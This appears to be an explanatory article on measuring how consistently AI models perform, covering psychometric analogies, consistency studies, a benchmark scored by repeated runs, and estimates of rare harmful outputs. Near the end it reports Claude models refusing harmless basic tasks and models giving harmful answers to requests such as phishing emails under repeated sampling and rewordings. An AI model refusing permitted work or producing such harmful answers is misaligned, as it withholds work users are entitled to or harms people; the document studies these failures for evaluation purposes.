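
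Later studies, starting with one by Kranzler in 1992, tested the rule on other tasks. Schubert's 2019 meta-analysis supported it overall, but the slowest responses had only a modest advantage over a person's average response time.

Lapses of attention could explain the rule, since they would show up mainly in the slowest responses. But the rule could also come from the shape of response-time distributions. In a simple model, every response takes a fixed 0.3 seconds plus a random thinking time, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds for quick thinkers and 0.3 for slower ones. The fastest tenth of responses ends at 0.32 seconds for the first group and 0.33 for the second, a gap of 0.01. The slowest tenth begins at 0.76 and 0.99 seconds, a gap of 0.23. The groups differ only in average thinking time, but the difference is far easier to see among slow responses.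 Slow responses are also more erratic, so this advantage depends on having enough trials.

People who want to report a model's worst results can cite the rule as an argument from outside AI that those results might be more informative than the average. But the evidence is indirect, because it concerns response times, which have no upper limit, while accuracy cannot fall below zero. With pass/fail scores, the worst result is a failure for every item the model sometimes gets wrong, whether its success rate is 20% or 95%. A fair test would need graded scores from dozens of models. Researchers would sort each model's scores into bands from best to worst and check which band best predicted the model's results on a separate benchmark.

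### What carries over to an AI model

The closest equivalent to a person is one version of a model together with its hidden instructions and settings. The settings count because the same weights vary more between runs at a high temperature than at a low one. Nobody can adjust a person's variability so directly. An occasion corresponds to a run, and a test question corresponds to an item.

A thousand copies of a model count as one individual observed on 1,000 occasions, not as 1,000 individuals. If researchers collect 1,000 runs from each of two models, they can estimate precisely how much each model varies between runs, but they still have a sample of two for any claim about AI models in general. Even a sample of 50 models may contain less information than a sample of 50 people, since many models come from the same developers or learned from similar data.

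The absence of memory between fresh runs is an advantage. Lord and Novick's 1968 textbook on test theory explains the true score with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which an interviewer asks a man the same question repeatedly and washes his brain after each answer. Starting a new run does roughly the same to a model. The model's success rate on an item is its true score on that item, and the tester can estimate it as precisely as the budget allows, without correcting for fatigue or practice. Fiske and Rice's type II variability, where one response affects the next, disappears between fresh runs but can return within a long conversation or in an agent that keeps notes.

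Parallel forms are harder to apply to AI models. Two versions of a test that are equally difficult for people may not be equally difficult for a model, as Sato's example shows, but testers can check this. If a model succeeds in 80 of 100 runs with one wording and 60 of 100 with another, the difference is more than three standard errors. The two wordings are not parallel for that model, and under classical test theory the difference is not random error. Generalizability theory, which extends classical test theory, separates differences between wordings from differences between runs.

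Psychology's explanations of variability are the part that applies least to AI models. Sleep and mood affect a person's performance from day to day. Variability falls from childhood into adolescence and rises again in old age, especially with dementia. A model's answers may vary only because two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. A large spread in a model's answers is therefore not evidence that the model is inattentive or immature, even when the statistics look like those of an inattentive person.

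Variability isn't always a fault. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that it helps people deal with a changing world, and that stability has drawbacks. Variability can be useful in a model too, since a user who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ.

### Studies that treat AI models as individuals

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The questionnaires covered topics including personality, moral views and attitudes to social hierarchy. Each model's answers were highly repeatable, though Kimi-K2's varied somewhat more than those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which ranked near the top for consistency. Repeated runs of one model were much more alike than runs of different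 models.

Fleeson found the reverse in people, who varied more individually than they differed from one another. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models got the same questionnaire under the same instructions each time, whereas Fleeson's participants were going about their lives. Switching between Chinese and English, which is closer to a change of situation, did make a model's answers less alike, though each model remained recognizable.

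The study also shows a limit to using human questionnaires on models. Even after retries, 13% of the questions had no valid answer. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Among the scales, it was highest on one of the extraversion scales, at 36%. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 6% of questions in Chinese and 34% in English. Some of these gaps may reflect refusals or formatting errors, but others suggest that a question about a person's social life or feelings has no clear meaning for a model. Shao and colleagues therefore interpret the profiles as patterns of response and do not attribute human personalities to the models.

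*Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) applied similar ideas to ordinary benchmarks. Its method, TraCE-LLM, used 135 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. Five models answered each question five times under each of three prompts, giving 10,125 responses. One prompt asked for an answer and a brief justification, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third, "adversarial" prompt warned that the question might be misleading and that the model's reasoning might be flawed. The same five models then rated every response from 0 to 10 for depth of reasoning and for originality, and the median rating became the response's score.

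Brom and colleagues conclude that depth of reasoning is more stable than originality. They measured stability with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.12 to 0.18 for depth and 0.18 to 0.54 for originality. But depth scores were also higher on average, which by itself lowers the coefficient.

Correcting for bounded scales can reverse which measure looks steadier. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the study reports a mean of 7.95 and a standard deviation of 1.22 for depth, against 6.88 and 1.32 for originality. Depth has the lower coefficient of variation, at 0.15 against 0.19, but the higher relative variability, at about 0.30 against 0.28. The order reverses for every model except GPT-4.1-nano, or four of the five. These standard deviations combine different questions, prompts and runs, so they do not isolate how much a model varies when it repeats the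 same item.

TraCE-LLM also includes an instability index, which measures how much a model's profile shifts when the prompt changes. The profile combines accuracy with the means and variances of the two ratings. Grok-3-mini had by far the highest instability, 1.09, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest, 0.27. But Grok-3-mini was also the most accurate under all three prompts. Its high index reflects changes in how it explained its answers more than in whether they were right. The prompts are also not equivalent items, since the adversarial one added a fifth answer option and an instruction for the model to question its assumptions.

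The study's main claim is an "adversarial compensation effect", in which smaller models become more accurate but less stable under the adversarial prompt. The overall scores support this only in part. GPT-4o-mini's score, a weighted measure of accuracy, rose from 0.70 with the plain prompt to 0.78 with the adversarial one, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The adversarial prompt combined warnings with an instruction to reason step by step. That instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 0.76, about two thirds of the full increase.

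Brom and colleagues also had three people rate 135 of the responses. The AI judges agreed with one another fairly well about depth of reasoning, and so did the people. But the correlation between the AI and human ratings was −0.02 for depth and −0.01 for originality, so the AI judges' depth ratings were not measuring what the human raters understood by depth.

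## The case for measuring the gap between ceiling and floor

The reliability gap is worth measuring because models with the same accuracy can need different improvements. Over four runs, the gap is zero for Model A and 34 points for Model B. Model A's developer would have to teach it to solve the items it always fails. Model B can already solve every item, so its developer would have to make it do so on every run.

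### Early measurements of the floor

*τ-bench*, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, tested agents in a simulated shop on 115 tasks such as returning a water bottle or exchanging a lamp. A run succeeded only if the shop's database ended in the one correct state and the agent gave the customer all the information the task required. GPT-4o, the best model in the test, succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

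If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others much less often. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the variation came mainly from what the customer said rather than from random sampling in the agent's replies.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, looked for the floor, a model's worst performance across rewordings of the same request. They took everyday requests to chatbots, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own, on a scale where 50 means equally good. For each request, the researchers recorded the highest and lowest scores across the original and its ten paraphrases,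 then averaged the highs and the lows separately over all requests.

Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29 on average, 55 with the best wording of each request and 9 with the worst. A user would get a score of 9 only by choosing the worst wording for every request. As expected, the gap between best and worst grew with the number of wordings, from 16 points with two to 45 with eleven.

Larger models in the Llama-2 family had higher averages but not smaller gaps. The average rose from 20 for the 7B version to 24 for the 13B and 29 for the 70B, while the gap went from 38 points to 47 and then 45. Part of the increase probably comes from the scoring scale, since a model with an average near zero has less room to vary.

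Cao and colleagues could not find a way to predict which wording would be worst. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, had no consistent relationship with the scores. They also showed models the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better answer. Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

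One method did raise the floor. At each step of writing an answer, the software averaged the next-token probabilities that the model computed under all eleven wordings. Every wording then led to the same answer, which necessarily eliminated the gap, but the method required several times as much computation. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31 this way, slightly above its old average, but Llama-2-13B-chat scored 17, seven points below its old average. A developer who aimed only to close the gap would consider even the 13B result a complete success, which is a good reason to report the floor and the average along with the gap.

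### Agreement without an answer key

Measuring a success rate requires knowing the right answers. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) reports accuracy and a *consistency rate*, which does not depend on the right answers. The consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree, averaged over all questions. For GPT-5's ten answers to the car wash question, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, so the rate is 53%. It would also be 53% if GPT-5 had chosen walking seven times and driving three times.

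The three researchers, all at Nvidia, tested nine open models on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, varying the prompt, the order of the answer choices and the random seed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B varied by only 2.3 points across five seeds, but its consistency rate was 54%. Many answers changed while the overall score stayed about the same, as with Terra on *CrossProjection*.

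Qwen2 7B, the smallest of the nine models, had low accuracy on MMLU-Pro but the highest consistency rate across seeds, at 92.5%. Nalbandyan and colleagues argue that if two models are about equally accurate, the one that repeats its mistakes is better. This is true for users who can learn which questions to avoid, but users who take a majority vote over several runs would do better with the other model, for the same reason that voting helps Model B and not Model A.

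Consistency rates are also hard to compare between tests. A model that guesses at random agrees with itself 20% of the time when there are five options, 10% when there are ten, and almost never on open mathematics problems. Every model in the study had its lowest overall consistency on mathematics, where it had to produce a whole answer instead of choosing a letter.

Agreement is most useful where nobody knows the right answer. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld hopes to use it to evaluate models on philosophical questions, and perhaps eventually to train them. Experts often disagree about the answer to such a question but can agree that two wordings of it deserve the same answer. In a preliminary experiment, Oesterheld had AI models slightly reword critiques of ideas on conceptual topics, approved 398 of the new versions by hand, and collected 20 to 40 ratings of each version from every model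 tested.

A simple comparison of average ratings would exaggerate the inconsistency. Two averages of noisy ratings usually differ a little even when the model treats both versions identically. Let x and y be the average ratings of the two versions over n runs each, and let s_x² and s_y² be the variances of the individual ratings. Oesterheld subtracts the expected effect of the noise:

squared difference = (x − y)² − (s_x² + s_y²) / n

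If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and n is 20, the correction is 0.001. Without it, a perfectly consistent model would appear to rate the two versions about 0.03 apart. Oesterheld then averages the result over all pairs and divides it by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. This division keeps a model from seeming consistent just because it gives every critique nearly the same rating. Cao and colleagues don't correct the best-to-worst gaps they report for noise, so part of each gap may be due to chance.

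Less consistent models also ranked the original critiques less accurately, but the relationship was weak. The correlation across 32 models was 0.38, so inconsistency accounted for about 14% of the variance in ranking errors. Including an extreme outlier lowered the correlation to 0.19. Oesterheld also tried 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature on the small model GPT-5 Nano and found a correlation of 0.24. A similar trial with Claude Haiku 3 gave 0.03. A tester without an answer key can therefore learn only a little about a model's competence from its consistency.

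### Building Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam combines repeated runs and equivalent items in a single score. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released it on November 24, 2026. The questions are meant to be easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models. They identified 23 skills behind these mistakes, such as counting objects and putting lists in order, and wrote new prompts for each skill. To qualify as a "seed", a prompt had to be simple to explain and solvable by a person without expertise, and it had to be one that a leading model would seem absurd for failing. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four runs. This produced 321 seeds.

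They then wrote four variants of each seed, changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image while trying to keep the skill tested and the difficulty the same. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once in four runs. For six seeds they could not find four such variants, which left 315 families of five prompts.

Four people attempted each of these seeds once, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed. They then audited the remaining 251 and dropped 115 of them for problems such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. They also removed one variant from each remaining family. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 58%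 of the prompts include an image.

People answered 90.8% of the surviving seeds correctly. They took a median of one minute on the 86 seeds that all four people solved. Kelly and colleagues published only 28 of the families to limit the risk that developers train models on the test.

### Scoring a family

Each model answers every prompt six times, without tools, for a total of 3,264 runs. With six runs, the standard formulas allow only a few possible scores for a prompt.

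| Correct runs out of 6 | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If one of six runs fails, pass^4 drops to a third, because 10 of the 15 ways to choose four runs include the failed one. Three successes are enough for a pass@4 of 100%, because any four runs must include at least one of them.

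The family scores combine four prompts. If a₁ to a₄ are the pass@4 scores of the prompts and b₁ to b₄ are their pass^4 scores, then

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^4 = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

family reliability gap = family pass@4 − family pass^4

Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of 16 runs succeeds, with four runs on each of four prompts. Family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 succeed. Kelly and colleagues also define versions with one run per prompt, such as family pass^1, which is the product of the accuracies on the four prompts.

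Suppose a model attempts each of the four prompts in a family six times and gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 runs right. Its accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. Its family pass@4 is 100%, so one failed run in 24 produces a gap of 67 points. If a second prompt also had one failure, family pass^4 would fall to 11%. Chance has a large effect on the score for any one family, so only averages over many families are informative.

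The ceiling in this system is very lenient. A model that always solves one prompt in a family and never solves the other three has a family pass@4 of 100%. Its gap is 100 points, even though its result on each prompt never changes.

### Results for 18 models

The table shows each model at the highest level of reasoning effort that Kelly and colleagues tested.

| Model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family gap (points) |
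|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 79.1% | 20.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 76.6% | 23.4 |
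| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 96.6% | 91.8% | 76.4% | 23.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 26.3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 95.6% | 88.4% | 68.9% | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% | 43.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% | 50.3 |
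| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 44.7% | 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 58.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

On this test, family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for every model, so the family gap is almost exactly 100% minus the floor and adds almost no information beyond it.

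Scores differ more between models when every run must succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on accuracy but by 29.4 points on family pass^4. The margins of error are also wider for this floor measure. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra is plus or minus 1.5 points on accuracy and 4.3 points on family pass^4, and for several weaker models the family pass^4 interval is about plus or minus 8 points.

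On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest comes from prompts that it failed in only some runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall is almost entirely of the first kind. On individual prompts, its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, only 0.4 points apart. It almost never solved about 11 of the 544 prompts and almost always solved the rest, so its 7.6-point gap comes from differences between the prompts in a family, not between runs of one prompt. At the other end of the table, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's pass@4 and pass^4 on individual prompts are 31 points apart, so it is inconsistent in both ways.

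The results for GPT-6.2 Sol show why both figures are useful. It solved 98.4% of prompts at least once (its pass@4), slightly more than Astra, but it solved fewer reliably. The difference in pass@4 is small enough to be due to chance.

### Failures within a family

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail elementary tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. Their main evidence is that models can solve at least one prompt in nearly every family. But a family counts toward the ceiling if a model solves just one of its four prompts, so a high ceiling doesn't establish that the model has the ability to solve all four.

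Their better evidence is that failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. An intraclass correlation measures how similar the members of a group are. It would be 1 if a model could reliably solve either all the prompts in a family or none of them, and 0 if failing one prompt made failing the rest no more likely. For the 12 best models, it is between 0.09 and 0.20.

Gemini 4 Carbon's scores illustrate the effect of such a low correlation. Its average pass^4 on individual prompts is 93.8%. If its failures on the four prompts were independent, its family pass^4 would be about 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. If it always succeeded or failed on all four together, its family pass^4 would be 93.8%. The actual figure is 80.5%, much closer to the value expected if failures were independent.

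When one of the top 12 models failed any run in a family, it failed on exactly one of the family's prompts in 61% to 85% of cases. Independent failures could produce percentages this high. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of causing a failure, 92% of the affected families would have exactly one failed prompt.

A model that lacked a skill altogether should fail several prompts that test it, so the low correlation is evidence against that explanation. But the model may still lack something the failed prompt requires. For example, one picture may hide part of an object that is fully visible in the other three. A model that can't handle partly hidden objects would then fail that prompt every time and pass the others, and this consistent failure would appear as unreliability in the family gap.

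### Whether models share their worst prompts

Comparing models can help separate these explanations. If each model failed at random, different models would fail different prompts. Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same prompt. At least two models failed in 122 families, and in 83 of these a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. Where three or more models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of them on average, compared with an expected 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

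In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts had only 11 failures combined. Something about that variant makes it harder for models in general, even though its logic and answer had passed the human audit.

Cao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about paraphrases. The seven models they tested almost never all shared the same worst wording for a request, and even the three Llama models agreed only 2% of the time. They concluded that the worst wording depends on the model and that a tester is unlikely to find it from features of the text alone.

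The conflict is smaller than it appears from these figures. Three unrelated models choosing among eleven wordings would pick the same worst one only 0.8% of the time (1/11 × 1/11), so 2% is low but above chance. For seven models, the probability is less than one in a million. Cao and colleagues also compared the full rankings using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. They found 0.238 for all seven models, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.11 between any two models' rankings, so the models agreed slightly about which wordings were bad.

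Differences between the tests probably explain much of the rest. Cao and colleagues changed only the wording of a request and kept its meaning. Every request has a worst wording by definition, even if its eleven scores differ only by noise. In that case, several models would rarely share the same worst wording. Kelly and colleagues often changed the picture or the question itself, which can make one variant harder for all models. They also counted only families in which models failed, and they had selected every prompt because earlier models failed it. Their sample is therefore likely to contain many prompts with a feature that misleads several models.

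If most models do worst on the same prompt, testers can share a list of difficult prompts and developers can work on the cause. A paraphrase that lowers only one model's performance is harder to plan for, because testers have to search again whenever the model changes.

### The effect of more reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort goes into it. Kelly and colleagues ran the models at low effort and at the highest setting.

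| Model | Effort | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low | 95.6% | 84.4% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Highest | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 86.4% | 71.4% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Highest | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Low | 97.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
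| Gemini 4 Neon | Highest | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, more reasoning removed nearly all the variation between runs but left its pass@4 on individual prompts unchanged. This took relatively few extra tokens, with average reasoning per answer growing from 14 tokens to 204. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved on both measures, so reasoning also helped it solve some prompts it couldn't solve before. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at the highest.

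Even a little reasoning can make a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a family pass^4 of 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

Reasoning helps much more with text and symbols than with images. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its family pass^4 from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort raised family pass^4 by 28.5 points on prompts about following strict constraints and by 1.9 points on counting objects. More reasoning steps can't correct a count if the model has misread the image.

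Most of the remaining failures involve vision. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Only 58% of the test's prompts include images. A second AI judge assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was only off by one or had a single wrong element.

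On text tasks, by contrast, the first judge found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure, and most involved small models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result but then wrote a different final answer. These are clear examples of a model failing to use an ability it has.

People and models found different kinds of task hard. On the full set of 315 candidate seeds, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%. The order was reversed for models on the final seeds, from 83% on vision to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to where a model's floor will be low.

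### Objections and replies

Kelly and colleagues selected prompts because models had failed them, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. They acknowledge this, but point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished writing the prompts. This shows that they didn't pick prompts to catch those 16 models, though newer models may still share weaknesses with the older ones used to filter the prompts.

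The last selection step made the test even harder. When the audit had flagged none of a family's variants, the researchers removed a variant that models passed most often. A family pass^4 of 92.4% therefore reflects performance on prompts chosen to be difficult, and the same model would probably have a higher floor on randomly chosen easy questions.

Another objection is that the variants are not always equivalent. In one family, the seed asks for the color of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants ask for the third letter of each word, every vowel, or the second consonant of each word. The pictures and correct answers differ too. Finding the second consonant requires an extra step, so a model could do worse on that variant without being inconsistent in any ordinary sense.

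In reply, Kelly and colleagues cite their audit and the similar average difficulty of seeds and variants. For the top 12 models, pass^4 differs by at most 4.5 points between seeds and variants. But a family can still contain one unusually hard variant when the averages are similar, and the variant that 15 models failed had passed the audit.

The human results are inconclusive because people attempted only the seeds, once each, so a person's family pass^4 is unknown. If someone had an independent 90.8% chance of solving each prompt in each run, it would be 0.908¹⁶, or 21%, close to the weakest model's score. Real human errors are probably less evenly spread, which would make the figure higher. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the gaps for only the 86 families whose seed all four people solved. These gaps ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 points, nearly the same range as for all families. This is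 good evidence that hard seeds are not responsible for the gap, but it doesn't show whether people would find all the variants as easy as the seeds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader. One mistaken grade can lower a family's score from 100% to 33%, so errors matter more here than on an ordinary benchmark. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% as possibly correct. At that rate, only about two of GPT-6.2 Astra's 73 failed runs would be grading errors. The check did not cover answers marked correct, so it could not detect any that were actually wrong.

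Gemini also generated most of the test's images, which might have favored Google's models. The results show no sign of this, since an OpenAI model scored highest on prompts with images.

Finally, the test counts refusals as failures. Only Anthropic's models refused, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.6% of runs. Its family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct. Kelly and colleagues reply that models should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. They also found that treating every missing answer as correct would swap only three neighboring pairs of models in the ranking. But a refusal is easier to deal with than a wrong answer, because the user can see at once that the model has failed and pass the task to someone else.

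## The case for measuring the rate of rare failures

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. It avoids harm in 99.9999% of runs, and the chance that 16 runs are all harmless is 99.998%. Neither an average nor a reliability gap from a few runs would distinguish it from a model that never gives a harmful answer. But a company that handles a million queries a day should expect about one harmful answer a day.

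The case for measuring tail risk, the probability and severity of rare, very bad outputs, rests on expected harm. This is the number of queries times the probability of a harmful output times the average harm of each one, the same arithmetic that gives the expected cost of wrong answers to customers. Supporters of measuring tail risk disagree with others about which number a test has to get right. They care less about whether a model's accuracy is 91% or 93% than about whether it produces a harmful output once in 10,000 queries or once in a million, much as engineers set a maximum failure rate for a part.

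If each query independently has probability p of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance when p is one in a million.

| Queries a day | Expected harmful outputs a day | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 2.5 billion | 2,500 | almost 100% |

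The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. At a million queries a day, the average is one harmful output a day, but 37% of days have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have more. If failures cluster, perhaps because many users ask about the same news event, days with no harmful outputs and days with many both become more common.

The last row of the table is realistic, since *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. Some failures are also much more common than one in a million. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used AI graders to label real ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, the graders flagged prohibited sexual content in about 110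 of every 100,000 responses, hateful content in 39 and prohibited content about self-harm in 3.7.

Ordinary tests can miss rare failures. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 produced no extremist content on those prompts, but Williams and colleagues found it in real traffic at rates of 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses.

### What a clean test shows

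A test without any failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If the true rate is p, all n independent runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can look for the highest rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At a million queries a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To support a claim of no more than one failure in a million at the same confidence level, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure.

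A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then take 4.7 million runs. A model must also be considerably safer than the target for a company to have a good chance of proving that it meets the target. Three million runs will produce no failures only 5% of the time if the model's true rate is exactly one in a million, compared with 74% of the time if it is one in ten million.

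Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than putting an upper limit on it. In plain sampling, the tester runs the model n times and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np). Reducing that fraction to 10% takes 100/p runs, which is 100 million for a failure that occurs once in a million runs. A failure that occurs once in a billion runs would take 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

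The bound applies only to the population that the runs came from. Three million runs of one query bound the failure rate for that query, while running three million different queries once each bounds the average rate across queries of that kind. Williams and colleagues tested for this average risk by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having a new model write the next response. They point out that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing it even once is under 10%.

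The bound also depends on whether the audit detects the failures. With about 700,000 responses, the 3/n bound would be 0.43 per 100,000. But Williams and colleagues claimed to rule out only new kinds of misbehavior more common than 2.86 per 100,000. They assumed that their audit would reliably recognize a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

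In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of individual queries using 313 harmful requests from the safety benchmark StrongREJECT, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. Five open models with safety training answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

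| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy run | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. The last column is like a pass@k for harm with k equal to 10,000, so even a request with a one in 10,000 risk of a harmful answer per run has a 63% chance of being counted. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the model usually gives harmful answers.

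The safety ranking also depended on the number of runs. With few runs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 runs it gave them to more.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in each run | 5% on a tenth of requests, zero on the rest | 0.01% on every request |
| Requests with a harmful answer after 1 run | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Requests with a harmful answer after 10,000 runs | 10% | 63% |
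| Harmful answers per million requests | 5,000 | 100 |

Model F looks worse after 10,000 runs, although in ordinary use it would produce only a fiftieth as many harmful answers. The volume-of-use argument therefore supports measuring the average risk per query rather than counting the queries that ever produce a harmful answer. The count matters more if one determined person can repeat a request thousands of times, because that person could get harmful answers to many more questions from Model F.

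A company also needs to know how often people make harmful requests. If one query in 1,000 is harmful, and the model answers one in 1,000 of those harmfully, the overall rate is one harmful answer per million queries.

### How rewording changes the risk

The wording of a request can matter more than the choice of model. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each request without trying to defeat any safeguards. For example, a request about using a drone to spy on people became one about monitoring individuals. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309.

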